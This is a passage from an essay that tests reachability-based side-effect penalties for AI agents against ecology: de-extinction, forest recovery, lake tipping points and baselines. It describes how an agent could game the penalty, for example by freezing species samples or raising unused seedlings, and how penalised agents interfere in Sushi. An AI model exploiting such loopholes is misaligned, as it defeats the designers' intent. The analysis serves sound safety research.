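All of these calculations assume that extinction is permanent. Suppose instead that the agent's model includes a laboratory that the agent could hire, with a 50% chance of restoring the bird from frozen cells. The reachability of states with a living bird is then 0.5 instead of 0, and the penalty for the extinction drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If the model treats success as certain, undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. The penalty falls even if the agent never hires the laboratory, because reachability depends on the best policy available, not on what the agent will actually do.

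A lookalike species could also reduce the penalty for an extinction. For large environments, Krakovna and colleagues describe a version of reachability that gives partial credit of e^(−δ) for reaching a similar state, where δ is the distance between the two states. If a state with the lookalike is 0.1 away from the state with the original species, the credit is 0.90, and nine-tenths of the loss counts as recoverable. That distance depends on whether the person defining δ bases it on coat colour or ancestry.

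This question became public on April 7, 2025, when the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a predator that died out in the Americas more than 10,000 years ago. According to *A Biotech Firm Says Its Genetic Tweaks of a Wolf Amount to 'De-Extinction'*, in Inside Climate News, the company altered 20 genes in grey wolf cells to produce certain dire wolf traits and implanted the resulting embryos in dogs, which gave birth to three pups with thick white fur. Colossal's chief science officer, Beth Shapiro, said that the company had never aimed for an exact replica and was trying to restore the extinct species' "functional presence".

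Within days, the US Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, complained that 97% of the species added to the endangered list stay on it, and blamed a system that he said favours regulation over innovation. At a department meeting he told staff to "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal". His examples of species to bring back included the kiwi, which is endangered but not extinct.

The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, which covers wild dogs and wolves, rejected the claim in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids*, published on April 18, 2025. It concluded that the three animals are neither dire wolves nor proxies for them under IUCN's own principles. Thousands of genes separate dire wolves from grey wolves, and Colossal had edited only a handful. The group found no evidence that the pups differ physically from grey wolves or resemble dire wolves. The mammoths and giant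 ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are also extinct, and grey wolves now fill the dire wolf's niche. The group also warned that talk of reversing extinction weakens the case for protecting living species.

Colossal disputes this assessment. Its reply, *IUCN SSC Alignment*, argues that the work fits IUCN's principles, though it too refers to a "dire wolf proxy project". Phil Seddon, who chaired the IUCN working group that wrote those principles, told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever". The biologist Vincent Lynch considers true de-extinction almost impossible, but accepts that companies can make modified organisms that look and behave like extinct species.

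The evidence so far supports the specialists. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals About the Future of De-Extinction* (2026) reports that Colossal announced two more pups on December 1, 2026, bringing the total to five. All of them descend from two male grey wolves, and none is a fertile female. The company would like DNA from 50 founders to create a population that breeds on its own, and it does not plan to release any animals into the wild. At most, it has restored a few dire wolf traits in some captive grey wolves. A model with a variable for whether dire wolves are alive should still set it to "extinct".

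Frozen cells have helped surviving species more than extinct ones. Zimmer and Einhorn (2026) report that the Frozen Zoo in San Diego, which has stored animal cells for about 50 years, thawed some from black-footed ferrets to produce clones that can add genetic diversity to the surviving population. The cells made a more diverse ferret population reachable again. But this project started with living ferrets, and a clone of a wholly extinct species, such as the short-lived clone of the Pyrenean ibex, has no population to join.

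Biobanks of this kind are about to grow. On June 25, 2026, the US Fish and Wildlife Service and Colossal announced a partnership to store biological material from threatened species. According to Zimmer and Einhorn, Colossal aims to hold samples from every species protected under the Endangered Species Act, which has more than 2,300 listings worldwide. The Department of the Interior (2026) says the agreement doesn't commit any federal funds. It runs for five years, either side can end it, and Colossal would then keep the samples it had collected at its own expense. Oliver Ryder, a geneticist at the organisation that runs the Frozen Zoo, saw some risk in relying on a company with such a short history.

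Even Colossal describes extinction as permanent when it argues for the biobank. Its chief executive, Ben Lamm, compared each species to a library whose knowledge "disappears forever" when the species is lost (Phelan, 2026, *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup*).

For now, a model should put the chance of reviving an extinct species from frozen cells at or very near zero. A more optimistic figure would shrink the penalty and give the plantation agent an easy way to prepare for draining the swamp. The agent could first freeze a few samples of each rare species, and the model would then count their extinction as largely reversible. Zimmer and Einhorn describe a similar worry about people, with conservationists increasingly concerned that genetic engineering and attempts at de-extinction will erode support for protecting habitat, at a time when the US government is already weakening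 protections on land and water.

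## Do they register habitat loss that could be restored?

Unlike an extinct species, a felled forest can often return, and on much tropical land it would do so if the agent left the ground alone. Because reachability depends on the best available policy, the undiscounted penalty for clearing such a forest is zero, as it was on the plot with the beetle. The penalty stays at zero even if the agent farms the land forever.

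For the animals that lived in the forest, what matters is whether the trees will return. In practice, they mostly don't.

### How often cleared forest comes back

*Long-term (1990–2019) monitoring of forest cover changes in the humid tropics* (2021) reports that trees were regrowing on 13.5% of the deforested area at the end of 2019. A third of that regrowth, or about 4.5% of the deforested area, was more than ten years old.

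Regrowth is also often short-lived. *The ephemerality of secondary forests in southern Costa Rica* (2018) uses aerial photographs from 1947 to 2014 to track forest across 320 km². People cleared half of the regrown forests again within 20 years and 85% within 54 years. In Brazil's Atlantic Forest, roughly a third of young regrowth disappears within eight years, according to earlier work cited in *Forest connectivity boosts carbon recovery in regenerating Atlantic Forests* (2026). The law there lets landowners clear native vegetation for any purpose during its first stage of regrowth. *The pan-tropical age distribution of regenerating tropical moist forest* (2025) also concludes that the potential of natural regrowth is going unrealised, and calls for an end to repeated clearing.

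A designer could add this risk to the agent's model as a chance event, but the undiscounted penalty would still be zero. The Costa Rican figures fit a steady risk of about 3.5% a year. At that rate, a regrowing forest has about a 1.5% chance of surviving for 120 years, roughly the time its mix of tree species needs to recover. But if regrowth starts again after every clearing, one attempt will eventually succeed. Undiscounted reachability would therefore still be 1, which makes the penalty zero, even though the average wait would be about 1,900 years.

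### How long recovery takes

Discounting makes the penalty depend on recovery time, which varies widely with what has to recover. *Multidimensional tropical forest recovery* (Poorter, Craven and colleagues, 2021) compared 2,275 plots at 77 sites in the American tropics and West Africa to estimate how long abandoned farmland takes to reach 90% of old-growth values. The estimates were about 5 years for soil carbon, 37 years for the number of tree species, and 120 years for species composition (which species grow there and in what proportions). Tree cover can return even sooner than soil carbon. The humid-tropics monitoring counts land as secondary forest once regrowth has been visible for three years.

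These differences directly affect the penalty. The table below uses the plot with the beetle, γ = 0.99 and one-year steps, and varies only the test for whether the forest is back.

| What has to recover | Years | Discounted penalty for clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Tree cover, by the monitoring definition | 3 | 0.015 |
| Soil carbon | 5 | 0.024 |
| Number of tree species | 37 | 0.154 |
| Species composition | 120 | 0.349 |

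The penalty for the same clearing is more than twenty times as large if "forest" means the original mix of species instead of a green canopy. Adding the Costa Rican risk of repeated clearing would raise the last figure to about 0.49, almost as high as the 0.498 for killing the beetle.

The recovery times are averages from fairly favourable places. Most of the farmland had seen light or moderate use, and Poorter and colleagues expect recovery to depend on nearby forest to supply seed. They also inferred change over time by comparing plots of different ages, which assumes that the plots at a site started alike and changed in the same way.

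Older plots suggest that species composition may take more than 120 years to recover. *Incomplete recovery of tree community composition and rare species after 120 years* (2023) describes eight one-hectare plots in Panama that had been regrowing for 40 to 120 years. Tree diversity matched that of old-growth forest by 40 years, and forest structure did by 90. Rare species were still missing at 120 years, and old-growth specialists were scarce.

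Animals and microbes recover at their own rates. *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest* (Metz, Farwig and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 groups of organisms, from bacteria to trees, across 62 plots in lowland Ecuador. After 30 years, abundance and diversity had on average regained more than 90% of old-growth levels, and species composition about 75%. On former pasture, the bat community needed an estimated 18 years to regain 90% of its old-growth composition, trees 95 years and ground mammals 295. The estimates for trees and ground mammals are extrapolations, because the oldest regrowing plot was 38 years old.

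The two studies measured different properties of soil and got different results. Poorter and colleagues measured carbon, nitrogen and density, which all recovered within a decade. Metz and colleagues sampled bacteria and, at a depth of half a metre, found no sign that the old-growth community was returning on former pasture or former cacao land. A state description with one variable for "soil" could therefore show full recovery or none, depending on what the variable measures.

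How quickly forest regrows also depends on where it is. Matsuo, Poorter and colleagues (2026), in *Multidimensional Recovery of Young Secondary Forests in Human‐Modified Tropical Landscapes*, revisited 122 plots in Australia, Ghana and Mexico every year for up to five years after farming stopped. On average, differences between the six landscapes explained 54% of the variation in how the forests developed, and differences between plots within a landscape explained another 39%. Regrowth started from a higher level and went faster where people had farmed less intensively. A model with a single regrowth time for all forest would therefore set the penalty too low on land worn out by farming and too high elsewhere.

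### How the agent's ability changes the penalty

Recovery time also depends on what the agent can do. On the plot with the beetle, the penalty for clearing the forest would fall from 0.197 to 0.024, about an eighth as much, if the agent could regrow the forest in five steps instead of fifty.

A lower penalty for the fast agent makes sense if it replants, because the land then spends less time bare. But the penalty is lower even if the agent never plants a tree. The plantation agent could reduce its penalty by raising seedlings before felling the forest, and then never plant them. More capable agents would also incur smaller penalties for the same damage, although they can probably do more damage.

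How much an agent could speed up recovery depends on the ecosystem. Axelsson and Ilstedt (2026), in *Ecological Constraints on Tropical Forest Recovery Challenge the “Long-Term” Vision*, studied logged and burnt rainforest in Borneo that had been actively restored, partly by planting many tree species. After 20 years, 1.7% of the surveyed trees were more than 75 cm thick, compared with 4.1% in pristine forest nearby. They project that the restored forest will need about 57 years in total to match the pristine forest's density of large trees, and up to 144 years for its largest trees to grow as large as those in the pristine forest. An agent with a lot of money and machinery could plant the whole site in a season, but it would still have to wait for the trees to grow.

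Restoration has had better results in salt marshes than in streams. *Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning* (Haase, Allen and colleagues, 2026) combined 66 studies to compare restored streams with degraded streams and with target streams, which were in the condition restorers were aiming for. Restored streams still took up less nitrate than target streams, and none of the nine processes studied moved detectably closer to target conditions over time. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because only one of the nine differed clearly between degraded and target streams. *A Global Review of Salt Marsh Restoration* (De Lauretis, De Battisti and colleagues, 2026) found that most methods brought marshes close to natural conditions on average, though results varied widely across studies.

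A designer could remove the reward for unused ability by fixing the recovery time in advance, for example at the time natural regrowth takes in that landscape. The penalty for clearing would then be the same for every agent. But it would no longer reflect real improvements in restoration, and someone would have to supply a recovery time for each type of habitat.

The effect of discounting also depends on the length of a time step. An agent that adjusts water gates every day might plan in one-day steps. If γ is still 0.99, a forest that needs 37 years to regrow has a reachability of about 10^(−59), so clearing it incurs practically the same penalty as killing the beetle, as does any change that takes two years or more to undo. To match the yearly figures in the table, the daily γ would have to be about 0.99997. The discount factor therefore has to suit the speed at which the ecosystem recovers,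 and a value chosen to make training work well may be far off.

### What is lost in the meantime

Even a forest that recovers completely provides no benefit while it is gone. Suppose a forest provides one unit of benefit a year, such as clean water for a village, and future benefits are discounted by the same factor γ as reachability. If the forest disappears for T years and then recovers fully, 1 − γ^T of its total discounted future benefit is lost. The reachability of the intact forest drops by the same amount. With γ = 0.99 and T = 50, both are 0.395.

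The discounted penalty can therefore stand in for lost benefits only if restoration begins at once. If the agent farms the land for 30 years before letting the forest regrow, the share of benefits lost rises to 0.55. If it never stops farming, the village loses all the benefits. Felling the forest reduces reachability by 0.395 in all three cases.

The calculation also doesn't include how much survives the damage. In the Ecuadorian plots, the bat community in active cacao plantations kept 72% of its similarity to old-growth forest, while the tree community kept 1%. If two kinds of damage take equally long to undo, they lower the reachability of the intact habitat by the same amount, even if one leaves most of the wildlife in place and the other leaves bare ground.

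Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues measured this shortfall in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (2017), which pooled 348 studies covering 3,035 plots in forests, grasslands, wetlands, rivers, lakes and the sea. They defined the recovery debt for each measurement as the area between its recovery curve and its level in an undisturbed or pre-damage ecosystem. Per year of recovery, ecosystems fell short of that level by 46–51% in the abundance of organisms, 27–33% in species diversity, 32–42% in carbon cycling and 31–41% in nitrogen cycling.

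These percentages probably overstate how far recovering sites fell below the reference level. In more than a third of the measurements, the recovering site started or stayed above that level, and Moreno-Mateos and colleagues treated any excess as a negative effect. This can be reasonable, since polluted water often has too much nitrogen, but a young forest with more birds than an old one would also count as having a shortfall. The studies also differed greatly from one another, and most did not report how much their measurements varied.

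*Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems* (2009), an earlier synthesis of 240 studies, found that recovery was often much faster than the centuries or millennia some had predicted. The two findings are compatible, because an ecosystem can recover within a few decades and still have far fewer plants and animals for most of that time. For this reason, Moreno-Mateos and colleagues concluded that restoration is an inadequate alternative to protection, even where recovery is eventually complete.

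A model that tracks only populations has no variable for individual animals. If clearing land kills some frogs and the frog population later returns to its old size, the model shows a full recovery despite those deaths. Anyone who thinks the deaths of individual animals matter in themselves would need a separate penalty for them.

Places that people value for their history raise a similar problem. A replanted grove might have the same species as the old one, but it would not contain the trees that the villagers' ancestors planted. Felling the grove is irreversible if the state description identifies individual trees, but reversible if it lists only species and sizes.

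In Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment about this choice, a robot takes a short cut through a pool and kicks a bucket of water into it. If people care only about having a bucketful, the robot can refill the bucket. If the water had a carefully adjusted balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work. If it came from the last bath of someone's late husband, nothing can restore it. Krakovna cited this example when she told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values.

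Someone has to decide which differences between the old forest and the new one are small enough to ignore. Describing everything in full detail would not avoid this choice. No forest returns molecule for molecule, so almost every action would then count as irreversible, even walking through the forest. The table of recovery times shows how much depends on the choice.

### Charging for restoration

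Another option is to set the agent's penalty at the cost of restoration. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, developed such a measure for a lake that fertiliser run-off can turn from clear to turbid. She defined the lake's resilience to a disturbance as the inverse of the lowest cost of restoring it afterwards. That cost is zero if the lake stays clear throughout, and infinite if the lake cannot be clear again by the end of a chosen period. The essay *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value* similarly defines the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back.

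Martin tried two versions of the cost. In the first, the cost is the time the lake spends turbid, and farmers are not allowed to make a loss. The best policy is to cut phosphorus as fast as the rules allow to the lowest level at which farmers still break even, and hold it there. The second version adds the farmers' losses to the time spent turbid, with a weight on each. It can then be best to cut phosphorus below the break-even level for a while, so that the lake clears sooner, and raise it again afterwards. The more weight is given to the time spent turbid, the deeper the temporary cut.

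An invented version for the forest plot could charge 1 point for each year without forest, plus the cost of any restoration work. If the forest regrows unaided over fifty years, the charge is 50 points. If a crew could restore it in five years for 30 points, the total would be 35. The quicker agent's charge is 30% lower, whereas its reachability penalty was seven-eighths lower. The reachability penalty doesn't include restoration costs. Martin's calculation also leaves out the manager's own costs, so the designer has to add them.

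Like reachability, her measure has the weakness that it describes only what could happen, because it is based on the cheapest course available under the manager's controls. An agent penalized 35 points when it felled the forest would have no further reason to call the crew.

Penalising the agent each year until the forest is back would give it that reason. A penalty measured against the intact plot and repeated at every step would do something similar, provided it was discounted. The design that Krakovna and colleagues favour penalises each change once, when the agent makes it. However, an agent whose job ends after ten years would never incur the later yearly penalties.

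The infinite penalty can also be too strict. With a period of 50 years, a forest whose species composition takes 120 years to recover counts as impossible to restore, so no reward could justify felling it. That may be right for old-growth forest, but it brings back the flat prohibition that stopped the agent from making an omelette. A finite penalty avoids this, but requires deciding how much to penalize each year without forest and when to stop. If the penalty ended after three years of visible tree cover, it would end more than a century before the original mix of species returned.

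## Do they register the collapse of an ecosystem?

The forests in the recovery studies regrew once farming stopped, but some ecosystems do not recover when the pressure on them ends, because the damaged condition maintains itself. Ecologists use the term "regime shift" for a large, lasting change from one self-maintaining condition to another. Shallow lakes are the standard example, and a one-line model of them is enough to show how the penalty behaves.

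### A lake with two stable conditions

In a clear shallow lake, light reaches the bottom and plants grow there. Fertiliser that washes in from farmland carries phosphorus, which feeds algae. If the algae grow dense enough to block the light, the plants die, and many of the animals that live among them disappear, including water fleas that graze on algae. Losing the plants therefore helps the algae, and the lake stays turbid. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, describe this process with one equation:

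dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water, a is the inflow from the surrounding land, and b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, for example when it settles or flows out. The last term is phosphorus that the lake releases from within. It is close to zero when the water holds little phosphorus, rises steeply at intermediate amounts and then flattens. This S-shaped curve allows the lake to have two stable conditions. All quantities are in scaled units.

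Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.6. The phosphorus level then stays constant at exactly three values: 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The middle value is unstable, so a lake that starts below 1/2 settles at 1/3, which is clear, and one that starts above 1/2 settles at 1, which is turbid. Two identical lakes with the same inflow can therefore stay in different conditions indefinitely.

If farmers slowly increase the inflow to the clear lake, the phosphorus level rises slowly to about 0.41 when the inflow is 0.102. Beyond that inflow, the lake can no longer stay clear, and the phosphorus level climbs to about 1.02 without any further increase in the inflow. Returning the inflow to 0.1 lowers the phosphorus level only to 1. The lake clears only when the inflow falls below about 0.090. Having to reduce the pressure well below the point that caused the change is called hysteresis.

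The gap can be much wider in a real lake. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) analysed long-term records from Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. The lake's underwater plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus exceeded 0.20 mg per litre, and returned only after phosphorus had dropped below 0.10 mg per litre.

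The value of b determines whether a flip is possible and whether it is permanent. If b is above about 0.65, the phosphorus level rises and falls smoothly with the inflow. Between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake can flip, but a large enough cut in the inflow brings it back. At 0.5 or below, a flipped lake stays turbid even if the inflow drops to zero, and only a change in b can clear it. Mäler and colleagues suggest that releasing certain fish might bring about that change. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) describes the same three groups among real lakes. Some recover when people reduce the phosphorus, some need extremely low inputs for a long time, and some need another kind of intervention.

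A designer would have to know which group a lake belongs to, and Mäler and colleagues note that parameter estimates vary considerably from lake to lake.

### Who controls the inflow

Suppose fertiliser from the plantation has flipped a lake with b = 0.6, and the phosphorus level is now 1. If the plantation is the only source, the agent can shut off the inflow, and the level falls back to 1/3 in about seven units of the model's time. Every level is still reachable, so the undiscounted penalty for the flip is zero. If γ is 0.99 per unit of time, the reachability of the original level drops by only 0.07. As with the felled forest, the penalty is this low even if the agent never shuts off the inflow.

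Most lakes have more than one polluter. Suppose neighbouring farmers add 0.095 of phosphorus and the agent adds 0.010, and the total of 0.105 flips the lake. If the agent then stops, the farmers' 0.095 is still enough to keep the lake from recovering. The phosphorus level settles at about 0.94, and the agent can no longer reach any clear state.

If the farmers instead add 0.080 and the agent adds 0.025, the total is the same and the lake flips in the same way, but it clears once the agent stops. The undiscounted penalty is therefore zero for an agent that adds 0.025 and substantial for one that adds 0.010. This is a reasonable measure of what each agent could still repair, but a perverse measure of harm to the lake, because it gives the bigger polluter no reason to pollute less.

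The penalty also depends on how the model predicts the farmers will behave. Mäler and colleagues examined a lake with b = 0.6 shared by two communities, each choosing its inflow in its own interest. They found two outcomes in which neither community would gain by changing its inflow alone. In one, the total inflow is 0.1012 and the lake is clear. In the other, the total is 0.2108, the lake is turbid, and both communities are much worse off.

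If the communities later agree to cooperate, they have to cut the total below 0.090 until the lake clears, and can then raise it to 0.1. An agent would count the clear lake as reachable if its model includes such an agreement, and as lost if its model treats the farmers' inflow as fixed.

### A lake that stays turbid

With b = 0.4, the clear lake flips if the inflow stays above about 0.042. The flip takes time, so an agent that controls the whole inflow can still prevent it by shutting off the inflow before phosphorus reaches 0.5. Above 0.5, the lake releases phosphorus faster than it loses it, and the level rises to 2 even with no inflow.

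Without discounting, the penalty is zero until the phosphorus level passes 0.5. If the model records the lake only as clear or permanently turbid, the penalty then jumps to 0.5, because the agent has lost one of two states. A more detailed model spreads the increase out. Suppose the state is the phosphorus level on a scale from 0 to 2.5, with every level weighted equally. Crossing 0.5 makes a fifth of the scale unreachable at once, so the penalty jumps to 0.2. It grows to 0.8 as the level drifts up to 2, but by then the agent can no longer do anything about it.

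Discounting does give some warning, because the lake recovers more slowly the closer it is to the point of no return. In the table, the original condition is a phosphorus level of 0.2, the agent shuts off the inflow completely, and γ is again 0.99 per unit of time.

| Phosphorus level when the agent stops | Time to return to 0.2 | Drop in the reachability of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
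| 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.49 | 15.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.499 | 25.3 | 0.22 |
| Above 0.5 | Never | 1 |

The warning is weak and comes late. Most of the loss still occurs at the threshold, and a profitable enough harvest could outweigh a drop of 0.15.

Adding chance to the model would make the penalty respond earlier, as it did for the dozen frogs. If a storm has a 10% chance of washing in enough phosphorus to push the level past 0.5 before the agent can lower it, the reachability of the clear lake falls to 0.9 while the water is still clear. But someone has to know how large storms can be and where the threshold is.

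An agent without this information has good reason to operate close to the threshold. Mäler and colleagues calculated the best constant inflow for a lake with b = 0.6, weighing the benefits of farming against the damage from phosphorus. Even when they valued the lake enough to make keeping it clear worthwhile, the best inflow was 0.1, about 2% below the level that causes the flip. They warn that a small mistake could then do great harm. When they valued the lake much less, the best choice was to let it turn turbid.

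The threshold can also move. In the simulations by Carpenter and colleagues, phosphorus slowly built up in the sediment and brought the lake closer to its threshold, until one large input set off an outbreak of very high phosphorus. Different ways of choosing the inflow changed how often outbreaks occurred, but none prevented them. A state description that covers only the water would miss this build-up, so the agent could keep the inflow constant and see no change in reachability for years before the lake flipped.

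### How common are sharp thresholds?

The lake model is useful only if real ecosystems behave like it, and ecologists disagree about how many do. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that try to push an ecosystem from one stable condition to another. *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) reviewed 35 of them. Thirteen showed alternative stable states, eight showed none, and fourteen were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short.

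The positive results came mainly from laboratories, where ten of the twelve conclusive experiments found alternative stable states, compared with three of nine in the field. Variable weather and frequent disturbance might keep real ecosystems from settling into two distinct conditions. The difference might also reflect how hard the test is outdoors. Schröder and colleagues counted a condition as stable only if it lasted long enough for all the original organisms to be replaced, which takes days for microbes but could take centuries for a forest.

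Observations from nature are harder to interpret. Capon and colleagues (2015) reviewed claims of multiple stable states in fresh water and found that most lacked convincing evidence or suitable data. The existing evidence came mainly from shallow temperate lakes.

The broadest negative result is *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020), which combined 36 meta-analyses with 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. If thresholds were common, the responses should become much more variable once the pressure is high enough to push some ecosystems past one, and the responses might also split into two groups.

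None of the 36 datasets split into two groups. Only three showed the widening that a threshold would produce: the effects of land-use change on mammal numbers, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. In most of the others, the damage either grew gradually with the pressure or showed no clear relation to it. Very small pressures sometimes had very large effects.

The other 33 datasets may still contain thresholds. When Hillebrand and colleagues ran their tests on simulated data with known thresholds, modest noise was enough to hide them. In *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) argued that pooling data can hide thresholds too. If each lake changes abruptly at a different phosphorus level, pooling hundreds of lakes produces a smooth curve. They cited extensive evidence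 of thresholds in individual ecosystems, and argued that people can avoid crossing a threshold without knowing exactly where it is, as users of a shared resource have done in behavioural experiments.

Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) replied that a list of positive cases cannot show how common thresholds are, because a study that finds no threshold is less likely to be published. They added that participants in the behavioural experiments knew in advance that a threshold existed, which managers of real ecosystems rarely do. They also worried that officials would treat limits as targets. When scientists give a range of safe catches for a fishery, for example, officials tend to set quotas near the top.

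The two sides agree that some ecosystems have thresholds and that these are hard to locate beforehand. For a reachability penalty, where a threshold lies matters more than how common thresholds are, because the undiscounted penalty for a flip depends on which side of the threshold the model puts the lake. The worry about targets is especially serious for an agent that maximises reward, because a penalty that is zero below a threshold and large above it gives the agent no reason to limit harm below the threshold.

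A single threshold may also be too simple a picture. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that slowly increasing pressure is just one of several ways to tip an ecosystem. Parts of a large system can also tip at different times and trigger one another. An agent with a separate model for each lake in a river system would miss such a cascade.

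### Looking for warning signs

An agent that doesn't know the threshold in advance might try to detect it from the lake's behaviour. The lengthening recovery times in the table are an example of critical slowing down, in which an ecosystem takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches this kind of threshold. Measurements of the ecosystem should therefore vary more overall, and each should be more similar to the one before.

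This has worked at least once in a whole lake. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) describes a Wisconsin experiment in which researchers gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish until the lake's food web shifted. Both signs appeared in the water and plankton data as the shift approached.

Results from ordinary monitoring are much poorer. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes around the world. They treated the algae and the tiny animals in each lake separately, giving 18 records. Only four showed the full pattern of a threshold with hysteresis, and no lake showed it in both groups. Several others changed abruptly in other ways.

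Most of the warning signals did no better than chance. Signals that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, and a recent machine-learning model performed poorly. An agent that relied on these signals would often get no warning before a flip, or get a false alarm. The Wisconsin researchers had the advantage of knowing what they were doing to the lake and when.

### Collapse without a flip

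IUCN defines the collapse of an ecosystem type by what that type has lost everywhere it occurred. A regime shift is one way an ecosystem can change, but collapse doesn't require one, because the loss can happen gradually.

In a lake with b = 0.7, for example, the phosphorus level rises smoothly to 1 as the inflow rises to 0.2. An agent that controls the inflow can bring the level down again, so a model of phosphorus alone gives an undiscounted penalty of zero. But if the turbid water kills off a fish species found only in that lake, clearing the water will not bring it back. The collapse is then partly irreversible even though the rise in phosphorus can be reversed, and the penalty reflects this only if the state description includes the fish. A model that tracked only the surface area of the Aral Sea would have had the same flaw.

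The penalty for flipping a lake also depends on how many have already flipped. Suppose a district has the last ten clear lakes of their type, all with b = 0.4, and the agent can permanently flip any of them. If the model records each lake only as clear or turbid, the arithmetic is the same as for species on the island. The first flip adds 0.5 to the undiscounted penalty, and the tenth adds about 0.001, although the tenth completes the collapse of the ecosystem type. The penalty would give an agent that had already flipped nine lakes almost no reason to spare the last.

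The Red List of Ecosystems avoids this by grading the risk of collapse long before collapse is complete. The grades depend on the thresholds between categories, so Keith and colleagues tested the effect of shifting all the thresholds together for 20 ecosystems. A 5% shift changed the status of about 5% of the ecosystems, and a 20% shift changed about 20–25%. The grades are therefore moderately sensitive to the thresholds, but a small error leaves most ecosystems in the same category. By contrast, a small error in the estimate of b can make a reachability penalty treat a permanent loss as no loss at all.

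### What a learning agent did near a tipping point

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an agent with an ordinary reward and no reachability penalty on a simulated ecosystem with two stable conditions. An environmental parameter, which could stand for temperature, starts at 0.19 and rises steadily unless the agent acts. At about 0.215 the ecosystem drops from a rich condition to a poor one, and it recovers only if the parameter falls to 0.165.

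Each year, the agent observed the condition of the ecosystem and chose how much to spend on conservation. Its reward was the benefit from the ecosystem minus the cost of acting. That cost rose with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort in one year quadrupled the cost. The researchers compared the agent with a fixed rule that exactly cancelled each year's decline.

The fixed rule left the ecosystem too close to its tipping point. Random variation eventually pushed most of the 100 simulated ecosystems past it, and the rule was too weak to bring them back. The trained agent spent heavily at the start to move the ecosystem further from the tipping point. It earned less than the rule at first but had overtaken it by about the 200th of 500 time steps.

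The agent did nothing when the ecosystem was in excellent condition and sharply increased its efforts near the tipping point. After a collapse, it usually continued those efforts, often long enough for the ecosystem to recover. The agent stopped trying when the ecosystem was close to zero, which happened in 3 of the 100 runs. The researchers think the strategy could be improved, because the agent's responses changed unevenly from one condition to the next.

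The result is encouraging because the agent learned to keep a margin of safety that nobody had programmed. However, its reward already included the value of the ecosystem, and a general penalty on side effects is supposed to work without that. A plantation agent rewarded only for palm oil would have no reason to spend anything on conservation.

Adding an undiscounted reachability penalty might not have helped the three abandoned ecosystems either. If a large enough effort could still have restored them, their rich condition remained reachable, and the penalty would have been zero. The agent gave up because restoring them required too much effort, which the penalty doesn't measure.

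Later work has focused on what to do when nobody knows the right model. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (2023) questions whether identifying a nearby tipping point is enough to produce a good management strategy. It points to algorithms that skip this step and learn from repeated successes and failures. In a real lake with a b of 0.4, the first failure would be permanent, so the agent would have to fail in a simulation instead, with the threshold in roughly the right place.

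## What should the damage be compared with, and how are delayed losses counted?

Most of the calculations so far have compared damage with a plot, island or lake that would have stayed intact without the agent. Real landscapes keep changing whatever the agent does. Ponds fill with silt, neighbours fell trees, and species die out because of damage people did decades ago. The choice of baseline determines which of these changes count against the agent.

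### The starting state

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for lost states even if it did not cause the loss. This is why agents in the Sushi gridworld took the customer's plate off the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues report that both relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with this baseline, where 1 is the best possible score. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so adding these penalties made things worse. The unreachability penalty did not lead to interference, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always 1, and interfering could not reduce it.

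An agent could block succession, the natural replacement of one community of plants and animals by another, for the same reason. Suppose a pond beside the plantation is slowly filling with silt and turning into a marsh. The agent can flush out the silt with its gates but cannot turn a marsh back into a pond. If it lets the pond fill in, it can no longer reach one of the two states, the pond, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 0.5. The agent can avoid this penalty by flushing out silt for as long as it runs, even though nobody asked it to preserve the pond.

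Krakovna and colleagues formally define interference in their work on future tasks. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when it receives only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects and none for its task, it can earn more by some course of action than by the default, such as doing nothing. Their simplest example has two states and a one-way change between them that happens by default, like the silting of the pond. An agent rewarded for keeping randomly chosen goals reachable will block the change unless the new state is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely to be a goal as the old one. With γ = 0.99, the marsh would have to be at least 100 times as likely to be a goal as the pond. In Sushi, agents with this reward interfered in every episode, and adding a comparison with a default course of action reduced the interference to zero.

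Stopping succession can be right. Jamin, Peintinger and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants*, note that people usually mow fens in the canton of Zürich once a year, which keeps out shrubs and trees. But people chose to keep those fens open, whereas the starting state depends only on when someone switched the agent on, so an agent deployed a century later would protect the marsh instead of the pond.

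### The state had the agent never acted

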